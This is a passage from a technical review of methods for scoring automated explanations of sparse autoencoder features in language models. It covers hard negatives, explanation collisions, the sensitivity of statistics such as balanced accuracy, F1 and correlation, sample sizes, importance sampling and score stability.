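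Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven designs. One known cause is that narrower features replace general ones.

The sensitivity figures are much higher than the clarity scores for SAEs of the same size, which suggests that more of the failures come from the explanations than from the features. The comparison is rough because the SAEs come from different layers, and because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped being active when their texts were shortened. This removed 51 per cent of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent from those with a million. More direct evidence comes from early trials in the same experiment, in which adding an automated description to the generator's prompt made the new texts less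 likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues concluded from the texts they inspected that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

### Whether generated texts are a fair test

Language models may write texts unlike the ones that normally activate a feature, or cover only part of a concept. EleutherAI gives the example of a generator that writes texts with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop". It could make the explanation "the word 'stop'" look accurate, since every text it writes would activate the feature. Puri and colleagues criticise earlier generated test sets for containing only 5 to 20 texts, often with a rigid sentence structure or a focus on particular tokens. Such sets are poorly suited to abstract concepts.

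Tian and colleagues tested the first objection with human judges. The judges saw 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature and 24 real texts that had activated one, without being told which were which. They compared each text with the feature's known examples, and rated 79 per cent of the generated texts and 83 per cent of the real ones as indistinguishable from those examples. They called only one generated text unrelated. The failures were therefore rarely due to off-topic texts. However, a model may respond to differences that people don't notice, and the check covered only features with high interpretability scores.

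The generated texts were also reasonably varied. The table gives the share of pairs that had a run of identical tokens in common.

| Pair of texts for the same feature | At least two tokens | At least five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real active texts | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One generated and one real | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated | 27.9% | 4.3% |

The generator rarely copied long passages, but its texts shared short phrases with one another more often than natural texts do. Even texts with varied wording may miss part of a concept, because the generator is given only 15 excerpts.

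These limits matter more when an explanation passes than when it fails. A text that clearly fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature is a counterexample, even if a language model wrote it. But if all the generated texts activate the feature, the explanation may still be too broad in ways those texts don't cover. Misses are easier to find in natural text, where a researcher can look up the feature's activations. Huang and colleagues and Puri and colleagues both looked for misses this way and used generated texts only to find false alarms.

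### Hard negatives

Natural text can also reveal false alarms if a researcher chooses the inactive texts carefully. For the "stop" feature, a sentence about a bus stop would be a hard negative. In their 2025 work on falsifying explanations, Ma and colleagues report that inactive sentences similar to active ones expose broad explanations more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods.

The SAE itself can also supply hard negatives. It often splits a concept among several features with similar decoder directions, so a text that activates one of them is likely to resemble the texts that activate the feature being tested. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but had not fully dealt with texts that activate both features, which are not negatives. Delisle and Tan score explanations once against random inactive texts and once against texts that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction.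 The difference between the two scores indicates how much an explanation benefits from easy negatives.

How much hard negatives lower a score depends on how many the test contains. The table shows this for the explanation "the word 'stop'", assuming the scorer applies it without mistakes and therefore has a hit rate of 1.

| Inactive texts in the test | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
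| 100 random texts, none with "stop" | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 random texts and 50 with "stop" | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 texts with "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |

None of these false-alarm rates applies to natural text. To estimate the natural rate, a researcher also has to know how common the hard negatives are. If they make up a share w of all inactive texts, then

F = w × F_hard + (1 − w) × F_random,

where F_hard and F_random are the false-alarm rates on hard negatives and on all other inactive texts. In the "stop" example, about 0.3 per cent of inactive 32-token texts contain "stop", so F is about 0.003. That seems small, but active texts are ten times rarer still, which brings precision down to about 0.09. The calculation works here because every false alarm contains "stop" and a program can count the word. For most explanations, the random texts also produce some false alarms, and a researcher needs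 a large sample of them to measure F_random accurately.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, also built hard cases to expose both false alarms and misses in features that supposedly represent reasoning. They suspected that such features respond to surface cues that often accompany reasoning, so they inserted cue tokens into other text to see whether the features activated. They also had a language model write texts that contained the cues without the reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but left the feature inactive. None of the features passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

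Wang and colleagues used a similar design to test their SAEs on whole passages. A language model wrote new paragraphs that kept a type of reasoning, the broad topic and the approximate length but removed every known cue word and its variants. It also wrote paragraphs that used the cue words in ordinary content without the reasoning. Every SAE was tested on the same paragraphs, with features and activation thresholds fixed in advance, so none could benefit from an easier set. A feature that tracks the reasoning should be active on the first kind of paragraph and inactive on the second, while a feature that tracks the cue words should do the opposite, even though both might look the same on ordinary text.

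### When one explanation fits many features

An explanation can describe a feature correctly and still fail to identify it. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. The paper studies 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, using features for which researchers had already written short explanations by hand.

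The 722 features had only 235 different explanations among them, and 82.1 per cent of the features had the same explanation as at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features. McCann measures how much an explanation narrows down the choice of feature, in bits:

information = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given explanation, and the sum runs over the distinct explanations. With four features, two of them described identically, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. For the 722 features, it was 6.65 bits out of 9.50. The 2.85-bit shortfall means that a reader who knows only the explanation is about as uncertain as if there were seven equally likely features to choose from.

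These figures overstate the problem because a user usually knows which model and layer a feature comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 combinations of layer and model component, an average of fewer than six in each. McCann also accepts that a model may represent the same concept in several layers for good reason. But knowing the location does not help when features in the same layer and component share an explanation, as ten features with the explanation "she" do.

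Some of the hand-written explanations were also too short. They averaged three words, and separate notes on the "plural nouns" features mentioned differences such as algebra, scientific writing and position in a sentence. McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide even more, but didn't measure this. Counting identical wording would probably find fewer collisions among them, because they are longer and, as Boggust and colleagues found, their wording varies even for a single feature. Finding the ones that describe the same thing in different words would require comparing their meanings.

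Detection scores can't reveal a collision, where two different features have the same explanation. If both features are active on the same test texts, their scores must be identical. Even if their activity differs somewhat, an explanation such as "plural nouns" can score well for both, because randomly chosen inactive texts rarely test the difference between them.

McCann's proposed discrimination score tests whether an explanation separates a feature from its neighbours. It works as follows:

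1. Find the k features whose active texts overlap most with those of the feature being tested.
2. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the feature being tested and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Have a language model estimate, from the explanation, how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the text that activates the feature gets the higher estimate, then average over the neighbours.

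An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. For example, if a neighbour of the "don't stop" feature responds to bus stops, the language model can't use "the word 'stop'" to tell their texts apart. With the correct explanation, it should choose the right text every time. The pairs exclude texts that activate both features, which avoids the difficulty in EleutherAI's earlier attempt. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the model judges 64 texts, fewer than the 200 in Paulo and colleagues' detection test. McCann proposes the score without running it, and its results may depend on how a researcher chooses the neighbours.

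He also suggests an easier correction, which divides a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. But the count includes features in other layers and even in another model, which a user would be unlikely to confuse with the feature being explained. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by wording each explanation slightly differently, without adding any information about the feature.

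## Which statistics notice a wrong explanation

Hard negatives change which texts a scorer judges, but the statistic calculated from the answers also matters, because some scores hardly change when an explanation becomes twice as broad. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 statistics on this point, after showing that the evaluation methods of 19 studies share one mathematical form.

In this form, every score is a function of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per input. The activation vector, a, holds the activations of the neuron or feature. The concept vector, c, holds the probability that the explanation fits each input. Evaluations differ in the function they use, where c comes from (people, labelled data or a model), whether an input is a whole text or a single token, and which inputs they include.

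In a common kind of study, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the explanation fits them. This measures recall, the share of active inputs on which c is 1. In OpenAI's simulation method, c is the list of predicted activations and the function is Pearson's correlation.

The choice of function matters, as the "pets" neuron shows. It is active on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals. Intersection over union (IoU) is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

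| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animals" the same score as the correct explanation, "pets", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pets". Only IoU scores "pets" higher than every other explanation.

### Halving and doubling a concept

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity tests. Both start from a neuron and the concept vector of its correct explanation. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the vector to 0 with probability one half, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which simulates one that is too broad. Neither test changes the activations, so a useful score should fall in both.

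The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and ignored any fall of 0.001 or less. A statistic passed if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both tests. They used real neurons from image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2, along with units trained to detect features of birds. They also simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, at five frequencies from about one input in two to one in 10,000. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell.

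| Statistic | Real neurons: missing labels | Real neurons: extra labels | Ideal neurons: missing labels | Ideal neurons: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IoU | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| AUROC | 95 | 59 | 100 | 60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 | 100 | 60 |
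| Correlation, top-and-random | 88 | 60 | 100 | 44 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Plain accuracy | 24 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both the missing-labels test and the extra-labels test. Recall, AUROC, balanced accuracy and top-and-random correlation fail the extra-labels test, so they favour explanations that are too broad. Precision fails the missing-labels test because removing labels at random raises a real neuron's precision about as often as it lowers it. Precision fell in only 46 per cent of cases.

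The results for precision also matter for tests that use generated texts. When a model writes texts from an explanation, researchers set c to 1 for those texts and to 0 for all natural ones, although some natural texts fit the explanation too. The concept vector is therefore missing some positive labels, and researchers have to choose a statistic that missing labels don't affect. Such a statistic cannot show that an explanation is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision on generated texts with recall on natural ones, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL.

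An explanation that is too broad usually makes mistakes on related inputs, which random labels don't imitate well. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, replacing each class with the next broader category in the WordNet dictionary. The same statistics passed and failed as with random labels, but balanced accuracy fell for 65 per cent of neurons instead of none. A WordNet category can contain many classes, so it often more than doubles the number of inputs labelled with the concept.

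### Why broad explanations of rare features score well

For the ideal neurons, balanced accuracy fell in every trial at the three highest frequencies and in none at the two lowest. The formulas explain this. Suppose a neuron is active on a share p of inputs and its explanation fits exactly those inputs. Doubling the concept adds labels to another share p of inputs, all of them inactive. The hit rate stays at 1, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0 to p/(1 − p). The scores become

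precision = p/(p + p) = 1/2

balanced accuracy = 1 − p/(2(1 − p))

correlation = √[(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p))].

With yes-or-no labels, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The table gives the results for a feature active on one input in 10,000.

| Score | Correct explanation | Explanation twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0.9999 |
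| Balanced accuracy and AUROC | 1 | 0.99995 |

Balanced accuracy divides the false alarms by the number of inactive inputs, which is very large for a rare feature, while precision divides the hits by the number of inputs that the explanation fits, which has doubled.

Balanced accuracy falls by only 0.00005, so whether it passes depends on the smallest fall that counts. For one classifier, lowering that minimum from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the share of neurons with a large enough fall from 23 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues give a better criterion, under which a statistic passes if its fall stays above some fixed size however rare the feature is. F1 passes because it always falls by one third, but balanced accuracy fails because its fall shrinks towards zero as the feature gets rarer.

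The tests did not include d-prime, but its response can be calculated from its formula, z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Because d-prime is infinite for a perfect explanation, this example uses a hit rate of 0.90 and doubles the false-alarm rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Since z(0.0001) is −3.72 and z(0.0002) is −3.54, d-prime falls by 0.18 whatever the hit rate, here from 5.00 to 4.82. For a feature active on one input in 10,000, the same change lowers precision from 0.47 to 0.31.

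A fall of 0.18 in d-prime is easier to see than a fall of 0.00005 in balanced accuracy, but it is still small. A drop in the hit rate from 0.90 to 0.865 would lower d-prime by the same amount. With 100 active texts, the standard error of d-prime from the hit rate alone is about 0.17, so a test of ordinary size could not reliably detect the change.

### The fault in top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both tests on uniformly drawn inputs but fails on top-and-random samples. Each top-and-random sample contained 25 inputs with very high activations and 25 random ones. Only the random inputs can reveal the extra labels. If each has such a label with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

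| Frequency of the concept | Chance that the random inputs include an extra label | Trials in which correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The two columns agree almost exactly. Correlation falls when the sample contains an extra label and stays the same when it doesn't. So the main fault in OpenAI's simulation scores was the sampling, and using a statistic other than correlation would not have fixed it. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why neurons with very high simulation scores had low F1 scores in the earlier work on GPT-2 XL.

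The same problem affects F1 in an ordinary detection test. With 100 random inactive texts, the doubled concept has about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm, and without a false alarm F1 stays at 1. F1 passes the sanity tests because Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it over whole datasets with known labels.

### Neurons whose function is known

In the sanity tests, the wrong explanations are altered versions of the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran an experiment with real alternative explanations. They used neurons whose function is known in advance, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier or for one token in GPT-2. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, ranked the pairs, and checked whether the correct ones came first.

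This ranking was scored with AUPRC because nearly all the pairs are wrong. A value of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every wrong one, and random scores give a value close to 0. Correlation's AUPRC of 0.877 therefore measures how well correlation picks out correct explanations across many neurons, not how strongly the explanations correlated with the activations.

The table gives the average over ten settings, along with three of the settings that used the same image classifier.

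| Statistic | Average | 1,000 classes | Classes and broader categories | Same, with labels from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.703 |
| F1 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.699 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.576 |
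| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.491 |

When the candidates were only the 1,000 class names, every statistic in the table was nearly perfect. Differences appeared when the researchers added about 400 broader categories, with a neuron for each. A broad category such as "animal" has perfect recall for a neuron that detects one breed of dog, so recall can't rank the breed above it. Top-and-random correlation fell by more than half, while ordinary correlation fell only slightly.

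The labels in the last column come from SigLIP, an image-and-text model, rather than from the dataset. This is closer to using a language model as the scorer, as a researcher might. With these labels, correlation's lead over AUROC shrinks from 0.23 to 0.01, and AUPRC scores highest, at 0.751.

Label errors may be part of the reason. Suppose a scorer wrongly marks 1 per cent of unrelated texts as matches, and the feature is active on one text in 10,000. Even with the correct explanation, precision is only 0.0099. An explanation that covers twice as many texts lowers it only to 0.0098, because it adds few false alarms to those the scorer already makes. The large falls in precision and F1 therefore occur only when the labels are nearly perfect.

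Cosine similarity averaged 0.867, almost as high as correlation. It is correlation without first subtracting the averages, so adding a constant to every activation can change it. On neurons trained to detect bird features, adding 1 lowered its result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other statistics unchanged. SAE features are zero on most inputs, so their averages are close to zero, and cosine similarity should usually agree with correlation.

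None of the ten settings used SAE features, and most used neurons in a model's final layer. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently. They trust the sanity tests more, because the effect of rarity follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

### When hit and false-alarm rates are the better choice

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are insensitive to how rare a feature is, which is also an advantage. An explanation with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 gets the following scores on a common feature and a rare one.

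| Score | Active on 1 text in 100 | Active on 1 text in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| d-prime | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The scorer separates active from inactive texts equally well in both cases. Someone who compared the explanations by F1 or correlation would wrongly conclude that the second explanation is worse, when its feature is just rarer. This matters when researchers compare SAEs of different sizes, whose features may differ in frequency.

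Hard negatives can make a test based on hit and false-alarm rates sensitive again, as they did for the explanation "the word 'stop'". The sanity test can't use them, because it adds its extra labels to random inputs that nobody could choose in advance.

AUROC is still used with deliberately chosen negative examples. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for SAE features, compares each submitted feature's activations on texts that express a concept with its activations on contrasting and neutral texts. The score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with negative values set to zero. The benchmark treats the concept as the ground truth and the feature as the detector, so a low score means that the feature doesn't separate the concept from closely related ones.

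Another option is to combine statistics that fail different tests, as F1 does with precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the harmonic mean of two balanced accuracies, one for each direction of prediction. It passed both sanity tests, and on the classifier with broader categories it scored 0.889 for ranking explanations, nearly as high as correlation. But balanced accuracy includes precision when the concept is the fact being predicted, so the combined score again depends on the base rate.

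### How many inputs a test needs

Detecting a small false-alarm rate takes many random inactive texts. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent texts is (1 − F)ⁿ. When none appear, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on F is the value that makes this chance 0.05. That limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses ten inactive sentences per feature, so the exact limit for an explanation with no false alarms is 26 per cent.

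A scorer would have to judge 30,000 inactive texts without a false alarm to show that F is below 0.0001. Distinguishing a rate of 0.0001 from one of 0.0002 takes more texts. With 30,000, the expected numbers of false alarms are three and six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 100,000, they are 10 and 20. Judging 100,000 texts costs about six dollars per explanation at the price Paulo and colleagues report for detection with Llama. That is affordable for one important feature, but scoring an SAE with 16,000 features would cost nearly $100,000.

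Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error of several statistics. They treat the concept as the fact to be predicted. With n randomly drawn inputs, a concept present on a share ρ of them, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured score is within the following distance of the true one:

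accuracy: √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

AUROC: √[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)].

For 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the worst-case limit on the estimation error is 0.014 for accuracy. For AUROC it is 0.43 if the concept is present on one input in 1,000, which is too large to be useful. Lowering the AUROC limit to 0.05 for a concept present on one input in 10,000 would take about 7.4 million inputs. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but in simulations with a concept present on one input in 1,000, AUROC was still much less reliable than accuracy or IoU at the same sample size.

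Yan and colleagues suggest choosing a statistic that settles quickly when the concept is rare, but such a statistic is of little use if it doesn't respond to a wrong explanation. Accuracy settles fastest, yet doubling a concept with a frequency of one in 10,000 lowers it by only 0.0001, far less than the limit of 0.014.

For a given n, AUROC's limit is tightest when half the inputs are positive and half are negative, because this maximizes ρ(1 − ρ). For 100 inputs of each kind, the limit is 0.19. Picking the best of many candidate explanations widens the limits, because each candidate is another chance for a misleadingly high score. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for accuracy on 10,000 inputs rises from 0.014 to 0.023.

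### Choosing inputs and correcting for the choice

A researcher can judge fewer inputs by using importance sampling, which means oversampling the informative inputs and correcting for it. If an input has probability p(x) under uniform sampling and q(x) under the chosen scheme, its result gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). The weighted average has the right expected value as long as every relevant input has some chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues note that even top-and-random sampling could pass the extra-labels test with a proper correction.

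Suppose a feature is active on ten texts out of 100,000, and its explanation fits those ten and ten others. A random sample of 200 texts would probably include none of the 20. Suppose instead that a model that takes little compute first flags 100 texts that might fit the explanation, including all 20. The researcher draws 100 texts from the flagged group, with replacement, and 100 from the rest. On average the sample contains ten hits and ten false alarms, so the researcher can see that the explanation's precision is 0.5.

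Flagged texts make up 0.1 per cent of the collection but half of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.002. The ten false alarms then represent 10 × 0.002/200, or 0.0001 of all texts, which is the correct share. Without the weights, the false-alarm rate would appear to be about 0.05.

The method depends on how accurately the cheap model flags texts. A text from the unflagged group has a weight of about 2. If the model missed a false alarm and that text entered the sample, it alone would add 0.01 to the estimated rate, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate would still be right on average over many samples, but the estimate from any one sample could be badly wrong.

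Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied importance sampling to human ratings of vision models. Estimating the correlation between explanation and activation over all 50,000 test images would cost about $600 per explanation with three raters per image. They instead favoured images where the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, each minus its average, had a large product. This took about one thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for a similar error. Sampling by activation alone also beat uniform sampling, but by less. The version published in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations* keeps the technique.

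Another problem was that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept is present in one image in 1,000, a single rater who judges 1,000 images will wrongly accept about 130 and probably find the one image that contains it. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 0.01, two yes answers raise the probability to only 0.31, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. With SigLIP's estimate as the prior, this method cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

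These savings let them evaluate 1,000 explanations for $720, with two raters on each of 90 images per explanation. Based on their trials, they expected the estimated correlations to be off by 12 to 16 per cent on average. The best of five explanation methods, which fits a concept to the whole range of a neuron's activations, had an average correlation of 0.19. The other four, two of which use large language models, averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues think those two did poorly partly because they rely on the strongest activations. The best method uses SigLIP to find its explanations, which could give it an advantage when SigLIP also supplies the prior, but it also came first with a uniform prior.

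Sampling error affects the choice of explanation as well as its score. Yan and colleagues measure this by resampling the test images with replacement 100 times and running the explanation method on each new set. With CLIP-Dissect, the most frequent concept for a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 came up in 67 per cent of runs on average, and about three concepts covered 90 per cent of runs. With NetDissect, an older method, the most frequent concept came up in 79 per cent of runs.

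The researchers then report a set of likely concepts instead of just one, with a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the best concept. This guarantee requires the best concept to be among the candidates and to beat the others by a clear margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all resample the same images. If those images include no counterexample to an explanation that is too broad, none of the runs can reveal the mistake.

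## Whether the scores are stable and depend on the explanation

Besides the test inputs, a researcher scoring a feature chooses a text collection, an explainer and the examples to show the explainer. Two researchers will rarely make the same choices for the same feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measures how much a feature's score depends on these choices.

### Repeating the measurement

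The researchers aimed to score about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored each feature several times, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code as the corpus. They also varied the random draw, taking five different sets of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly. Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation, and the researchers tested the original wording and three paraphrases. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (FADE's measure of whether unrelated texts also strongly activate the feature).

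They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variance between features, which reflects lasting differences in how well they score, with the variance within features, which reflects how much one feature's score moves when the pipeline changes. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

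Suppose three features score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one draw and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on another. The ICC is 0.88. If the second draw gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 instead, the ranking reverses and the ICC is −1, the lowest possible value with two draws. The average is 0.7 on both draws, so it doesn't show the reversal. The ICC can be negative because the usual estimate of the variance between features subtracts the noise expected from the variance within features. This can leave an estimate below zero, although a true variance can't be negative.

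The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

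Rewording an explanation hardly affects simulation or detection scores, but a new corpus or a new draw makes every score unreliable. Detection has the highest ICC when the corpus or the explainer changes, but on new draws its ICC is poor and lower than fuzzing's. The researchers nonetheless call detection the most stable score overall and fuzzing unreliable throughout.

A feature's simulation score can be unstable even when its explanation barely changes. On all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking whether two explanations agree therefore can't replace scoring the feature again.

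Instability matters most to someone who selects the top-scoring features for further work. On both models, the top ten features by simulation or detection score on one draw shared, on average, at most about one feature with the top ten on another draw. For fuzzing, the top tens shared between two and three features on average. After rewording, by contrast, about nine of the top ten by detection score stayed the same. Ties cause some of the reshuffling, because with ten active and ten inactive texts, a detection score based on yes-or-no answers moves in steps of 0.05, and most features lie within a step or two of the average.

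The average simulation score also varied widely between draws. The five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent draws for each feature should give averages within a few hundredths of one another. The differences were much larger than that and followed the same order on both models, which suggests that the draws differed in something common to all features, such as which positions they took from each list of 100 texts. A common shift lowers the ICC without changing the ranking. But the top tens barely overlap, so the ranking must have changed as well.

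#### Pipeline choices against SAE architecture

The same researchers divided each score's variance among its sources. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 per cent, the corpus for 38 per cent, and the choice among three SAE designs for 2 per cent. Across all scores and both models, the design's share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 15 per cent. They conclude that pipeline choices affect scores more than architecture does, so a difference between the scores in two papers may come from their pipelines rather than their SAEs.

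The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets four pipeline choices against one and treats individual features differently. A researcher can follow one feature from corpus to corpus, but a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so only the averages of two designs can be compared. Those averages differ about as much as the averages for different corpora. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. The warning is well founded for papers with different pipelines, but weaker for two SAEs tested on the same texts in the same way.

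Corpus effects are not all noise either, since a feature may behave differently in different kinds of text. On the Pile, one Pythia feature got an explanation about products, services and technical processes, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia, it got an explanation about disclosures and directives, with a score of 0.44. But rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. Each corpus contained only 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, 115 were active on fewer than ten texts, which leaves few examples for writing or testing an explanation.

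As a stability check, the researchers propose that anyone who reports scores repeat the evaluation on several random draws, then report the ICC and how much the top features overlap. If the ICC is below 0.5, or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give, the scores should be interpreted with caution.

#### Why fuzzing can look both good and bad

Fuzzing's poor results are hard to reconcile with its agreement with human judgments. It had the highest correlation with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose later compared scores with people's accuracy on the intruder test, in which they pick out the one text in five that does not activate a feature. Across 105 features, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy, compared with 0.48 for detection scores.

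Both sets of results can be right, because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, except by chance. With a reliability of 0.35, its best value on new draws in the ICC table, fuzzing could reach a correlation of at most 0.59. A correlation of 0.77 requires a reliability of at least 0.59, so fuzzing must have been much more reliable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

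Fuzzing scores were probably unstable in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* because the test barely worked. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while the medians that Paulo and colleagues report are above 0.7. If nearly every feature scores close to guessing, there is little variance between features, and the ICC will be low. Paulo and Belrose also ran a larger test, with 100 prompts per feature for each automated score. The instability therefore comes more from a small test with a weak scorer than from fuzzing itself, but a user can't tell which kind of test produced a published score unless the paper reports a stability check. A stable score also isn't necessarily valid, since detection was more stable than fuzzing but agreed less with people.

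### Cues in the test items

A score can also be repeatable because the preparation of the texts reveals which ones are active. The same cues are present on every run, so an ICC will not detect the problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, from December 2026, tests for such cues with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text.

The clearest cue is in the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. In a typical run on GPT-2 small, the scorer judges twenty active and five inactive texts of 17 tokens each. The software that prepares the texts marks tokens in two different ways:

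- In an active text, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30 per cent of that text's maximum.
- In an inactive text, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens per active text, rounded up.

That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software leaves unmarked in the active texts. Suppose every active text has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three of its tokens. The software would then mark one token in each active text and three in each inactive one, so the number of marks alone is enough to tell them apart. In the real runs, active texts had 1.9 marks on average and inactive texts 3.6.

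A rule that answers no when a text has the same number of marks as the inactive texts, and yes otherwise, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 features and 1,001 runs. The language models that had scored these runs from the explanations reached 0.838. The rule has the advantage of being told the inactive texts' number of marks. A second rule isn't told this number and instead answers no to texts with the most marks in the run. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, it reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the first rule reached 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, but the second rule's lead over them was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so the study had to reconstruct them, and it confirmed the reconstruction by running a fixed version of the original software on every run.

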